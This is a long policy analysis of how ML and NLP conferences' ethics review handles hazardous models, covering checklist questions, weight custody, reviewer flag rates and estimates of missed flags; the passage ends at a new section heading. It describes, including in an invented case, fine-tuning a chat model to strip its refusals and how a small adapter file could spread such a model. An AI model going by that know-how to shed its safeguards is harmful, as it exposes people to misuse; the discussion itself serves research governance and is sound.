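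ACL reviewers were told that a missing ethics section does not justify an ethics review. The section is optional, so leaving it out breaks no rule. A reviewer can mention the omission to the action editor. Some conferences, however, may desk-reject a paper that lacks a limitations section.

This is a reasonable way to use limited time, because most papers without an ethics section are harmless. But it also means that failing to discuss a hazardous model's risks doesn't trigger an ethics review. Authors can answer A2 with N/A and write nothing about misuse. The paper then reaches an ethics reviewer only if someone recognises the danger from the technical description and gives a clear reason in the flag.

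Alikhani and Prabhakaran warn against flagging papers by subject. In their view, a paper on medical, legal or educational uses doesn't need a full review simply because the stakes are high. They mention dual use once, when they say that the dual-use nature of datasets on topics like misinformation doesn't automatically call for review. Their examples of papers that may deserve review involve marginalised communities or annotators who had to read traumatic material, and none involves a third party misusing a released model.

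Once a paper reaches ethics review, ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* limits the grounds for objecting. Reviewers look for a "substantial ethical issue", meaning an increased risk of harm beyond the current norms of language-processing research. They should describe each issue in terms of the ACL code of ethics or, if they can't, consider whether the community would agree that it is an issue. They should not rely on national or regional laws, since the authors may live elsewhere. One of the guidelines' examples of a bad review criticises authors for paying annotators less than the British minimum wage.

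The rule on national law makes sense for an international society. It would also stop a reviewer from objecting that posting certain weights breaks the European Union's rules on dual-use exports. The test of current norms is a bigger obstacle for a reviewer who objects to a public release, because many research teams routinely post weights publicly. The reviewer could answer that the relevant norm concerns the kind of model, and that few teams publish one trained to help with fraud. The guidelines allow either reading, and add that norms evolve.

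The code is broad enough to cover a hazardous model. Its principles include "Avoid harm" and thorough evaluation of a system's risks. ACL Rolling Review also lists dual use among the issues that may arise, but its examples of dual-use problems are failing to consider how an application may cause harm and failing to discuss ways to reduce that harm. Authors who discuss the harm at length and still publish the model's weights have not obviously failed at either.

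A sample review in the same guidelines goes further. It concerns a system that, if used, would "out" people as gay or transgender, sometimes wrongly. The imagined reviewer sees no way for the authors to avoid this harm with the work as it stands, and concludes that the best they can do is promise not to release the model, data or code. So an ACL ethics reviewer can object to the release itself, at least where the likely victims are easy to identify, though the only remedy in this example is a promise.

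The ACL Ethics Committee, which advises conference organisers, recommends a narrower scope. It says organisers should make clear that ethics chairs review how the researchers did the work, not its scientific quality or "future uses beyond what authors discuss". Taken literally, this lets authors set the limits of their own ethics review. Ethics reviewers could examine the use of a voice-cloning model for fraud if the paper mentions it, but not if the paper discusses only film dubbing. Authors who are more candid about misuse would therefore face harder questions.

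The committee's advice is inconsistent on this point. On the same page, the committee tells organisers to require disclosure of potential dual-use risks and to check that submissions adequately discuss potential misuse. Judging whether a discussion of misuse is adequate requires thinking of uses that the authors left out. An ethics chair may therefore handle a hazardous model differently depending on which paragraph the chair follows.

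The committee does not explain the limit, but there is a good argument for one. Alikhani and Prabhakaran remark that all research on language processing arguably affects people somewhere downstream. If any imaginable misuse were grounds for an objection, reviewers could object even to a spelling corrector, and authors would have no way to answer. The ACL Ethics Committee also has to consider the reviewers' workload. It recommends two to three weeks for ethics review, a triage system to remove unnecessary flags, and fixed terms so that the same people do not review every time.

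That argument is about predicting what other people will do. But authors post the weights themselves, often before or during review, so a reviewer can ask about it without making a forecast. An ethics chair could fairly treat the release as part of how the researchers did the work, like paying annotators and protecting personal data. Neither the committee's advice nor the reviewing guidelines treats it this way.

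## What the forms ask about storing and sharing weights, and what reviewers can inspect

ACL conferences ask authors about a model's licence and intended use, but not about who can get the weights. The NeurIPS code of ethics, printed in its 2026 handbook, includes a rule about sharing risky models, and authors must declare on the checklist whether their research conforms to the code "in every respect".

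### What the code of ethics tells authors to do

The clauses on models are under the heading "Impact Mitigation Measures", which NeurIPS introduces as a proposal. The strongest word in these clauses is "should", whereas elsewhere in the code NeurIPS writes that authors "must" pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and respect the terms of licensed datasets. The stand-alone copy of the code on the NeurIPS website has the same wording in these places.

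Under a clause on storage, authors should use encryption, anonymisation and privacy protocols to reduce the risk of leaks and theft, with stronger measures for sensitive material such as medical data. This clause refers only to data, whereas the clauses on documentation and licences have "data and model" in their titles, so NeurIPS probably had in mind the people described in a dataset, not those a stolen model could harm. Encryption would protect weights just as well, and a careful team could apply the clause to them, but a team that leaves a safety-stripped model unencrypted on a shared disk has not clearly broken it. The exception is a model trained on patient records, whose weights arguably count as sensitive data because the model may reproduce parts of those records.

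The clause on release does cover models. Under it, authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse or dual use with the safeguards needed for "controlled use of the model", for example by making users accept a code of conduct before they get access. This makes sense for a model that runs on the authors' own server, but if users can download the model, the authors get only each user's promise and perhaps their name. The clause is also written on the assumption that the authors will release the model, and NeurIPS gives no test for deciding that a model is too dangerous to share at all.

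Under the same clause, authors who expose a security hole in someone's system should follow the owner's disclosure procedure. The clause might cover a method for removing refusals from a company's chat model. After disclosure, the company could fix a model it runs itself, but not copies people have downloaded.

The third safeguard in the code is a licence, which authors should attach when they release a model, setting out its intended use and limitations to prevent misuse. As with the licence question on the ACL form, this gives the authors legal grounds for a complaint but does not stop anyone from obtaining the file.

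Under other clauses, authors should make released weights accessible, and every submission should include enough information to reproduce its results. This openness is useful even when the model is hazardous. If a team reports that its deceptive model fooled every lie detector the team tried, other researchers need the model to check the claim. People who design defences against backdoors need models with backdoors to test them on.

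The clauses don't strictly contradict each other. NeurIPS asks for access to weights "when releasing research artifacts", and it lists weights as only one of several things that can make a result reproducible, so authors who keep a model private can comply with every clause. Authors who release a hazardous model have to both control it and open it to scrutiny. The code does not rank these two aims, and gated release is the obvious compromise between them.

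The code's only outright prohibitions are hard to apply to a hazardous model. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, but a team that removes a model's safety training to measure the effect has a different goal. NeurIPS also prohibits the circulation of research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, that covers a model that writes fraud letters, but it also covers many papers on security holes. The chairs are unlikely to read it that way, because the code elsewhere includes guidance on publishing such papers responsibly.

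### The safeguards question

In item 11 of the checklist in its 2026 author template, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release" of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets.

The question about release safeguards is fairly new. The NeurIPS (2022) checklist had nothing on safeguards for models, and mentioned gated release only as an example of how authors might reduce a harm. NeurIPS has since softened its general question about negative impacts. The 2022 guidance said authors who identified such impacts "should also discuss" ways to reduce them, and the 2026 template says they "could also discuss" them. Other conferences have borrowed from the older form, including the International Conference on Machine Learning, whose paper guidelines (ICML,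 2024) started from the 2022 NeurIPS checklist.

Item 11 covers whether the paper describes safeguards, so a "yes" is weak evidence of how strong they are. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions, and safety filters, which differ greatly once the weights are public. Guidelines only influence people who intend to follow them, and someone running a downloaded copy can leave out a filter. Only restricted access limits who holds the file, but authors can answer "yes" if they describe any of the three.

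Answering "No" to item 11 is as safe as answering "No" elsewhere on the checklist. The item's guidance also says that many papers don't need safeguards and that authors should "make a best faith effort".

N/A is the least informative answer. On item 11 it means that "the paper poses no such risks", but under the form's general instructions it can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. Authors who built a hazardous model and kept it can also reasonably choose N/A, since the question is about release. A reviewer who sees N/A therefore can't tell whether the model is harmless, whether the authors never considered the risks, or whether they have a dangerous model that they don't plan to share. NeurIPS also does not define "high risk". Its first example is pre-trained language models, which would cover a large share of the field, so authors have to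 judge for themselves.

Authors have more reason to worry about item 4, on reproducibility, because NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably if the paper includes experiments. If the main contribution is a new model, other researchers should have some way to use it or rebuild it. NeurIPS accepts a hosted model or access for registered users, so authors don't have to publish the weights. But it also suggests providing an open dataset, or instructions for constructing one, so that others can rebuild the model.

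Publishing instructions for reproducing a hazardous model can undo the benefit of withholding its weights. If the model is a public chat model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, anyone with the examples and the training settings can make an equivalent at modest cost. If training took months on a large cluster, the instructions are much less useful to a criminal, and withholding the weights protects more. NeurIPS gives the same advice in both cases.

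Reviewers can still mark down a careless release. On the 2026 scoring scale, the highest score requires exceptionally strong reproducibility and "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and a reviewer may give the lowest score to a paper that leaves such considerations unaddressed. How much this helps depends on what reviewers count as addressing a problem, and many may accept a paragraph on misuse.

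### Custody of the weights

These rules all cover what authors publish. A model can also leak, or a colleague can pass it on, and that risk depends on who has copies and where they are kept. None of the sixteen items on the 2026 checklist covers this. Some are related, and the table pairs each question about storing and sharing weights with the closest checklist item.

| Question about custody | Nearest question or rule at NeurIPS | What authors have to report |
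|---|---|---|
| Who holds copies of the weights? | item 11, safeguards | how they control public release |
| Where are the intermediate checkpoints? | item 8, computing resources | type of processor, memory and storage |
| Who can log in to the server? | item 8, computing resources | whether it was an internal cluster or a cloud provider |
| When will the authors delete the model? | the code's clause on withdrawn datasets | nothing about their own models; they should not use data that its creator has taken down |
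| What happens to models the authors do not release? | item 13, new assets | N/A, because the paper releases nothing |

Intermediate checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that the training program saves as it runs, so that researchers can return to an earlier version or resume after a crash. Ten checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes. Researchers often leave them on a shared disk after the experiment because nobody needs the space yet.

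Item 8 is the closest NeurIPS comes to asking about models from unreported experiments. Authors must disclose whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments, including for preliminary or failed runs left out of the paper. Each of those runs may have produced a model, but authors don't have to account for the models, because the item is meant to help other researchers estimate the computing power they would need to repeat the work.

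There are three arguments against asking about custody of the weights on the forms. NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with the paper, and a detailed account of where a dangerous file is kept could help a thief, though authors could give those answers to the chairs in confidence. Reviewers also cannot inspect a university's server, so they would have to take the authors' word. Finally, many hazardous models are easy to rebuild from public parts, so guarding one copy achieves little. This does not apply to a model that was expensive to train or that depends on private data.

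### What reviewers receive

NeurIPS lets authors upload supplementary material such as code and data as a single ZIP file of up to 100 MB. Reviewers do not have to open it, according to the extended reviewing guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026).

Most language models are far too big for the ZIP. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which is 140 times the limit. Storing each weight in half a byte, as people often do to run a model on a laptop, still leaves a file 35 times the limit.

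Fine-tuning can produce a much smaller file. In a popular method called low-rank adaptation, researchers leave the base model alone and train a small add-on. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables. In a model of this size a table might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of adjusting all of them, the researchers train two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and the other of 8 by 4,096. Multiplied together, the thin tables give a correction for the whole large one, but they hold only 65,536 numbers. If the model has 32 layers and the researchers correct two tables in each, they train 64 pairs:

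64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers

At two bytes each, that is about 8.4 MB.

| File | Size | Compared with the 100 MB limit |
|---|---|---|
| full model, 7 billion weights, two bytes each | 14,000 MB | 140 times as large |
| the same model, half a byte per weight | 3,500 MB | 35 times as large |
| a small specialised model, 50 million weights | 100 MB | just fits |
| add-on with 4.2 million weights | 8.4 MB | about a twelfth |
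| 5,000 training conversations of 2,000 characters | 10 MB | a tenth |

The add-on works only with its base model, but many base models are free to download. If the 8.4 MB add-on removes a model's refusals, it is all a person needs to turn the public version into the hazardous one. Authors can therefore send reviewers a working hazardous model within the rules, or the training data to make one, and NeurIPS encourages them to include their code. They can also send none of it, in which case most reviewers would see only a description.

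The NeurIPS code and data guidelines let authors link to a large dataset at an anonymous web address, and the 2026 template allows an anonymised link for new assets in general. Such a link hides the authors' names from reviewers but does not by itself limit who can download the file.

Gating a file during review is awkward because reviewers who request access on Hugging Face would reveal their identity to the authors. NeurIPS warns reviewers that even an ordinary link may record their IP address. Authors who want to protect a hazardous model therefore have a reason to leave it out of the submission, which is safer for the public but prevents reviewers from checking anything about it.

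Reviewers who receive a model have their own copy of it. NeurIPS tells reviewers to keep submitted code and data strictly confidential and use them only for reviewing, and it forbids them to share submitted code with anyone else. Its confidentiality section does not tell them to delete the files afterwards. This hardly matters for an ordinary paper, but if a model gives instructions for poisons, several strangers whose names the authors will never learn may keep a copy on their own computers.

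### When reviewers run the code

NeurIPS warns reviewers about submissions that could harm their computers. Its submission system does not vet code, so NeurIPS advises them to run it in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine or a cloud computer with no network connection. This protects reviewers from malicious software in the ZIP file, but it does not help them decide whether authors should publish a model that writes malicious software for other people.

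Some computer science conferences, especially in security and computer systems, also run an artifact evaluation. Volunteers install the authors' software, check that it works as described, and often try to reproduce the main results. This is probably the closest that any reviewer gets to a model, and it tests whether the paper is right. If a paper claimed that its fine-tuned model answers 95% of harmful requests, the evaluators would send it harmful requests and count the answers. The model would pass if it answered 95% of them and fail if it proved less dangerous than claimed.

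In 2026, reviewers for the evaluations and datasets track at NeurIPS inspect code as part of ordinary review. The track's reviewing guidelines require authors to supply code at submission if their main contribution is something other people will run, such as an evaluation toolkit or a data generator (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers check that the link opens and that the code runs, is adequately documented, and contains no names. For evaluation tools, missing code means rejection unless the authors have a convincing justification.

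Datasets in this track must be open to every reviewer and area chair without a personal request to the lead researcher. Authors also supply a Croissant file, a standard dataset description that software can read, which NeurIPS uses to test automatically whether the data is accessible. Reviewers receive an automated report on the web address, hosting site and documentation, including whether the authors have filled in fields such as intended use and social impact.

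NeurIPS allows restricted access only in "rare cases", when it is necessary for ethical or public-interest reasons and the authors use an established and efficient process for checking applicants. A group that approves requests by email would probably not meet that requirement. Under the guidelines, a reviewer who can't get access or thinks the restriction is unjustified should contact the area chair.

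The opposite mistake, leaving dangerous data open, is harder to detect. Software checks every dataset for access problems, but it cannot tell from a working link that the dataset should have been gated. A reviewer has to recognise the hazard, as in the NeurIPS example of a child-safety dataset without a gate.

### An invented case

Suppose five university researchers take a public chat model with 7 billion weights and use low-rank adaptation to fine-tune it on 5,000 conversations in which an assistant helps with harmful requests. In their test, the original model refused nearly everything and the fine-tuned version refuses almost nothing. They conclude that this kind of safety training is fragile, which is a useful result, and decide not to post the weights. Their submission to NeurIPS includes the code but not the conversations.

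| Checklist item | Answer | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Yes | Appendix B explains how we built the dataset and gives all training settings. |
| 5. Open access to data and code | No | We supply the code but withhold the conversations because people could misuse them. |
| 8. Computing resources | Yes | We used four processors on an internal cluster, for 300 hours including failed runs. |
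| 9. Code of ethics | Yes | We have read the code and believe that our research conforms to it. |
| 10. Broader impacts | Yes | Section 7 discusses benefits for safety research and possible misuse. |
| 11. Safeguards | Yes | We do not post the model. Researchers can ask us for a copy. |
| 12. Existing licences | Yes | Appendix A names the licence of the base model. |
| 13. New assets | N/A | We do not release new assets with the paper. |

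Every answer is acceptable. NeurIPS expressly permits a "no" on item 5, and the group has a better reason for it than most. The answer on item 11 describes a safeguard that NeurIPS recommends.

The group's training program saved a version of the add-on every 200 steps, and the group ran it three times, so the department's cluster holds more than thirty versions. Anyone with an account can read the folder, including former students whose accounts still work. One author has moved to a company and taken a copy on a laptop. Another sent the best version to a co-author through a file-sharing link that never expires. Two people have asked for the model from private email addresses, and the group, which has no criteria for approving requests, sent it to both.

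None of this makes any answer on the form false. The group could argue that it has also met the release clause, since people have to ask for the model. It has probably not violated the storage clause, which is about data. A strict reader might say that the 5,000 conversations are data that need protection, which would be a problem if they are in the same folder. No reviewer would learn about the folder from the submission.

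A reviewer could ask who can read the folder where the weights are stored. The review form has space for three to five questions, and authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. But NeurIPS recommends questions whose answers could change the reviewer's opinion of the paper, and who can read the folder doesn't affect the paper's scientific merit.

An ethics reviewer might be more curious if somebody flagged the paper. NeurIPS's 2024 guidance asked ethics reviewers to comment on whether a flagged safety risk is valid and whether the authors have done enough to reduce it. This group discussed misuse, withheld the dangerous data and did not publish the weights. It would look better than a group that posted its model on Hugging Face with a warning, and in one respect it deserves to. But reviewers can inspect the second group's decision to post its model, but not the copies the first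 group kept.

The leak may not matter much for this model, because a person who wants a chat model without refusals can follow the recipe in Appendix B or look for one that somebody else has already posted. But suppose the group had built a model that designs toxic molecules and trained it on a company's unpublished test results. Nobody outside could rebuild that model, so all of the danger would come from the stray copies. The group could still give identical answers about where it ran the experiments and whether it will post the weights.

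### What outsiders can learn from published reviews

NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the area chair's summary and the discussion with the authors for every accepted paper, without the reviewers' names. Readers can therefore check, at least in part, how reviewers treated a particular model, including whether anyone asked about the weights and what the authors promised.

The public review record is weakest for papers that release dangerous models. Authors have two weeks to decide whether to make a rejected paper public, and a team whose paper NeurIPS rejected over a dangerous model has little reason to do so. Reviewers can also report a clear ethical problem to the area chair in a comment that the authors never see. NeurIPS promises to publish the discussion with the authors, which need not include such comments. A reviewer may therefore have raised the release of a hazardous model in private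 even if the published reviews don't mention it.

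## How often reviewers flag papers, and how reliably

Few papers reach an ethics reviewer, because a technical reviewer or area chair has to flag them first. In the years for which conferences have published figures, reviewers flagged about 3% to 8% of submissions. Nobody has published how many of those flags concerned a dangerous model.

### Counts by venue and year

The NeurIPS figures come from the people who ran its ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year the conference ran the process at full scale, after a pilot in 2020. NeurIPS (2023) later published totals for 2022 and 2023 together. NAACL (2021) published a similar account by the chairs of its ethics committee.

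The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another very large machine learning conference, publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so outsiders can count its flags. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) collected 185,194 ICLR reviews and searched for those where the reviewer had ticked the box to flag the paper.

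| Venue | Papers flagged | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021, main track | 143 | 1,797 | 8.0% |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 9,122 | 2.9% |
| NeurIPS 2022, main and datasets tracks | 474 | 10,858 | 4.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023, main and datasets tracks | 502 | 13,321 | 3.8% |
| ICLR 2022 | 107 | no yearly figure | unknown |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 | no yearly figure | unknown |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | unpublished | 21,575 | unknown |
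| ICML 2026 | unpublished | 24,661 | unknown |

These shares are only loosely comparable. NAACL asked reviewers to consider a list of ethics questions for every paper, which may have prompted more of them to flag papers. Many gave no reason, and the ethics chairs told them to supply one or remove the flag. This reduced the number of flagged papers across the main, industry and demonstration tracks from 156 to 113, just under 6% of submissions.

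The NeurIPS totals combine two very different tracks. In 2022 reviewers flagged 112 of 447 datasets papers (25%) but only 3.5% of main-track papers. In 2023 they flagged 11% and 3.2%. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) lists consent, privacy, anonymity and web scraping among the problems that came up with datasets, and a hazardous chat model might raise none of these.

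The 2022 figures also depend on who counted. Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired ethics review that year, reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, 500 in total. The next year's chairs reported 362 and 112 for the same conference, 474 in total. Neither post explains the difference. Papers changing track can't fully explain it, because the totals differ.

Flagged submissions rose most steeply at ICLR, tenfold since 2022. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 of them, including 1,100 in 2026. They don't give the number of submissions for each year, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the conference's growth. Growth probably doesn't account for all of it, judging by ICML, which received not quite four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2023 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Over the whole period, ICLR reviewers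 flagged a little more than 5% of submissions. The exact share is uncertain because Nishi and colleagues' total of 47,893 submissions includes those from 2021, for which they had no flags.

Not every paper flagged at ICLR gets an ethics review. In 2023, according to ICLR's account, five program chairs sorted 190 flagged papers and passed some to the ethics committee, which reviewed at least 20 in detail. The committee gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and reviewed lower-scoring papers only if the chairs were thinking of accepting them.

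NeurIPS appears not to have published a count of ethics flags since 2023. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives the numbers of submissions, reviewers and acceptances, but not of ethics flags. Outsiders cannot count the flags themselves, because NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged submissions and lets authors of accepted papers decide whether to publish their ethics reviews.

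ICML does not seem to have published a count of flagged papers either, but its ethics panel is small. Kim and colleagues list 56 ethics reviewers for 2026, one for every 440 submissions, while NeurIPS had 396 in 2023, one for every 34 submissions. If ICML reviewers had flagged 3% of papers and each had received two ethics reviews, as NeurIPS intended in 2021, each ethics reviewer would have had to write about 26 reviews on average. More likely, reviewers flagged fewer papers or the organisers dropped many flags before assigning ethics reviewers.

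### Why there is no figure for hazardous models

Reviewers who flag a paper choose from a fixed list of areas, which helps the organisers find an ethics reviewer with the right expertise. From 2021 to 2023, the NeurIPS list had no area for releasing a dangerous model. The table gives the main-track flags for those years. Reviewers could choose several areas for one paper, so the columns do not add up to the totals.

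| Area | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate data and algorithm evaluation | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Failure to comply with the code of ethics | not listed | not listed | 53 |
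| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
| "I don't know" | not reported | 38 | option removed |
| No area chosen | not reported | 80 | not allowed |
| Papers flagged | 265 | 362 | 395 |

The nearest area is inappropriate applications and impact, for which the 2021 form gave human rights concerns as its example. Reviewers chose it for 52, 47 and 76 papers, or 0.57%, 0.45% and 0.62% of main-track submissions. It would also cover a paper on police surveillance, so some of these flags, perhaps most, were unrelated to hazardous models.

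Reviewers might also have flagged a hazardous model under another category, plausibly privacy and security. From 2023 they could also choose failure to comply with the NeurIPS code of ethics, which includes a clause on controlled release. The counts for inappropriate applications, some dozens of papers a year out of roughly 10,000, therefore give a sense of scale, but the number of papers flagged for hazardous models could be higher.

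The 2023 percentages in the 2023 post are wrong because NeurIPS divided that year's counts by 362, the number of papers flagged in 2022, instead of 395, the number flagged in 2023. Inappropriate applications made up 19% of flagged papers in 2023, not 21%, and discrimination and bias made up 31%, not 34%.

Part of the apparent growth between 2022 and 2023 also comes from a change in the form. In 2022 reviewers could choose "I don't know" or leave the area blank, and they did so on up to 118 of the 362 flagged papers. In 2023 they had to name an area. Without those 118, inappropriate applications account for about 19% of the remaining flags in 2022, almost the same share as in 2021 and 2023. The figures therefore give little sign that reviewers became more alert to harmful uses over those three years.

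The 2026 NeurIPS form has boxes such as "Safety and security", which suit a hazardous model better, but NeurIPS has not published any counts for them. ICML still uses a list much like the old NeurIPS one. ICML's *Research Ethics* gives personally identifiable information as its example for privacy and security, and a paper connected to weapons as its example for inappropriate applications. ICML also tells authors they need not comprehensively address the risk of general-purpose methods "being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". A reviewer who is unsure about a released model could take that as a reason not to flag it.

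ICLR is the one conference where an outsider could work out how often reviewers flag papers over a model's release. Nishi and colleagues found flags in six areas but did not publish the number in each. Four of the 25 review histories they read closely concerned harmful applications, but they picked the 25 to cover a range of cases, so that share doesn't show how common such flags are. The reviews are public and the researchers posted their code for collecting them, so someone could count the harmful-application flags and then read the reviewers' comments to see which mention a model's release.

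A correct flag on a hazardous model might not have reached an ethics expert. Under ICLR's 2023 sorting rules, program chairs kept papers on technology with "potential ethical biases", including large language models and generation models, if there was "no deployment and no immediate harm". Most research models would fit that description, unless the chairs treated a public download as deployment.

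### Whether two committees flag the same papers

Reviewers rarely flag the same paper. At NeurIPS in 2021, a single reviewer raised the flag on 97% of the flagged papers, and more than one reviewer did so on only eight. Almost every paper had at least three reviewers. If they had flagged papers at random, at the rate they actually did, about three papers would have received two flags. Eight is more than that, but not by much. Some reviewers may not have flagged a paper because they knew that a colleague already had, which would hide some agreement. Nishi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 25 ICLR histories, where usually only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern.

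The 2021 program chairs also ran an experiment that allows a better test, described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They chose 10% of submissions at random and sent a copy of each to a second committee, with its own reviewers and area chair. They told neither committee about the other. After early withdrawals and rejections, 882 papers had two complete sets of reviews.

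| | Second committee flagged the paper | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged the paper | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the two committees had flagged 23 and 22 of the 882 papers at random, they would have flagged about 0.6 papers in common on average (23 × 22 / 882). They agreed more often than that, so they were responding to something in the papers. But about 87% of the time, when one committee flagged a paper, the other did not.

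In the same experiment, when one committee recommended accepting a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. For the few papers that one committee chose for a talk or spotlight, the other disagreed 89% of the time. Beygelzimer and colleagues call these choices especially arbitrary. Agreement is hard to reach on anything rare, and ethics flags were about as hard to reproduce as the choice of talks and spotlights.

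### Estimating how many papers reviewers missed

Biologists use a similar pair of counts to estimate how many fish live in a lake, a method called capture-recapture. They net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again later. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

The two committees are like two catches. The first committee had flagged three of the 22 papers that the second one flagged, or about 14%. Suppose it also flagged 14% of all the papers with an ethical problem. It flagged 23, so the total would be:

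23 × 22 / 3 ≈ 169 papers

That is 19% of the 882. Each committee would have missed more than 85% of the papers that deserved a flag. At the same rate, almost 1,700 of the 8,765 papers still under review when NeurIPS released the first reviews would have had an ethical problem, but reviewers flagged 265.

This estimate is uncertain, partly because it depends on an overlap of only three papers. An overlap of two would give 253, and an overlap of four about 127.

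The method also assumes that every flag is correct, but a reviewer might flag a paper because it is badly written. Two committees will seldom wrongly flag the same paper, so false flags add to the committees' totals of 23 and 22 but rarely to the 3 papers both flagged. This makes the estimate too high.

Ethics reviewers' verdicts give a rough idea of how many flags were false. Of the papers from 2021 that received two ethics reviews, neither reviewer saw an ethical issue in about 35%, the reviewers disagreed on 26%, and both saw an issue in the remaining 39%. The next table applies those shares to the duplicated papers, assuming the three shared flags were all genuine.

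| Flags treated as genuine | First committee | Second committee | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all of them | 23 | 22 | 3 | 169 |
| all except those where both ethics reviewers saw no issue | 15 | 14 | 3 | 70 |
| only those where both ethics reviewers saw an issue | 9 | 9 | 3 | 27 |

The estimate can fall by more than four-fifths depending on what counts as a real problem. Even in the bottom row, each committee flagged only a third of the papers.

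The method also assumes that every paper is equally easy to catch, which probably makes all three estimates too low. In practice, both committees will notice the obvious problems and miss the well-hidden ones, so the overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. The release of a model's weights could easily go unnoticed, since authors may mention it in one line of an appendix, which reviewers often don't have to read.

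### Flags on papers with no ethical problem

Samy Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had used the ethics flag on papers they simply disliked, for instance because the results were poorly presented. Consistent with this, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all papers, though the ethical concerns themselves may have caused a few of the rejections. Dislike doesn't explain every ethical concern, however. In one ICLR case, the reviewer who pressed the concern gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or a 5.

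Reviewers also flagged suspected plagiarism, which is a matter for the program chairs. They did so partly because the form gave plagiarism as an example under research integrity. Samy Bengio and colleagues thought the mistake would be easy to fix, but research integrity stayed on the list and drew 56 flags in 2022 and 63 in 2023, about one in six main-track flags. ICML now sends such flags straight to its program chairs.

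In 2022, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without naming an area of concern, and the form gave them no space to explain why. The ethics chairs had to read all 115, and they found no apparent ethical issue in 103. So at least a quarter of the 419 flagged papers they counted had no apparent issue, and the share could be higher because the chairs did not report a similar check on the rest. In the datasets track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue.

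In 2023, NeurIPS required reviewers to name an area of concern when they flagged a paper, and the flag rate fell slightly. The new rule is a simpler explanation for the drop than the one NeurIPS gave, that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, because the rule removed flags with no area named. In the main track, flags that named an area rose from about 2.7% of submissions in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023, according to the later chairs' figures. This rise doesn't prove that reviewers saw more problems, because some who would have left the area blank in 2022 may have just picked one in 2023.

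Reviewers of language research have the same habits. Alikhani and Prabhakaran list several mistaken beliefs behind false flags at ACL Rolling Review, such as the idea that every paper with human annotators needs an ethics review. Some reviewers flagged papers because they were about ethics.

### Papers that nobody flagged

Organisers can't easily count the papers that reviewers should have flagged but didn't, though searches of the submissions have found some. Late in the 2021 review process, the NeurIPS chairs searched for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, and separately for papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. Both searches found papers that reviewers had missed. The 2022 chairs searched for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" and again found papers with clear ethical problems, but neither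 group published how many it found.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) treats such misses as a known drawback of relying on ordinary reviewers to refer papers to a separate ethics committee. Area chairs could in principle catch what reviewers overlook, but at NAACL in 2021 they and their senior colleagues added only a couple of papers, which the ethics chairs blamed partly on how they had set up the submission software. As another check, ICLR's program chairs in 2023 discussed ethically doubtful papers in their final meetings with senior area chairs, whether or not anyone had flagged the papers.

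A keyword search would find some hazardous models. The 2021 search for face and voice generation covered one kind, and may well have found models that people could use for impersonation. Keyword searches work well for withdrawn datasets because authors who use one will normally name it. Papers on face and voice generation also use fairly distinctive terms.

Chat models without safety training are harder to find this way. Papers about removing a model's refusals use the words "jailbreaks" and "harmful requests", but so do papers about defending against such attacks. These words also don't show whether the model will be available to download. NeurIPS submissions are anonymous, so a public link to the weights may appear only in the final version. Many harmless papers also include a promise to release a model.

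Suppose that 100 of the 21,575 main-track submissions to NeurIPS in 2025 came with a hazardous model that the authors planned to post. The 100 is invented, since nobody knows the real number. Suppose also that a search found 80 of those papers and wrongly picked out 3% of the others.

3% of 21,475 ≈ 644 false matches

The chairs would have to look through 724 papers to find the 80, about nine for each one they found. That is more papers than reviewers flagged for all reasons at NeurIPS in 2023, and somebody would still have to ask each team with a hazardous model how it meant to share it. The chairs could shorten the list by searching only papers that report new assets on the checklist, but they would then miss a team that answers N/A because it is not releasing the model with the paper, and posts the weights a month later.

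## What ethics reviewers recommend and what conferences decide

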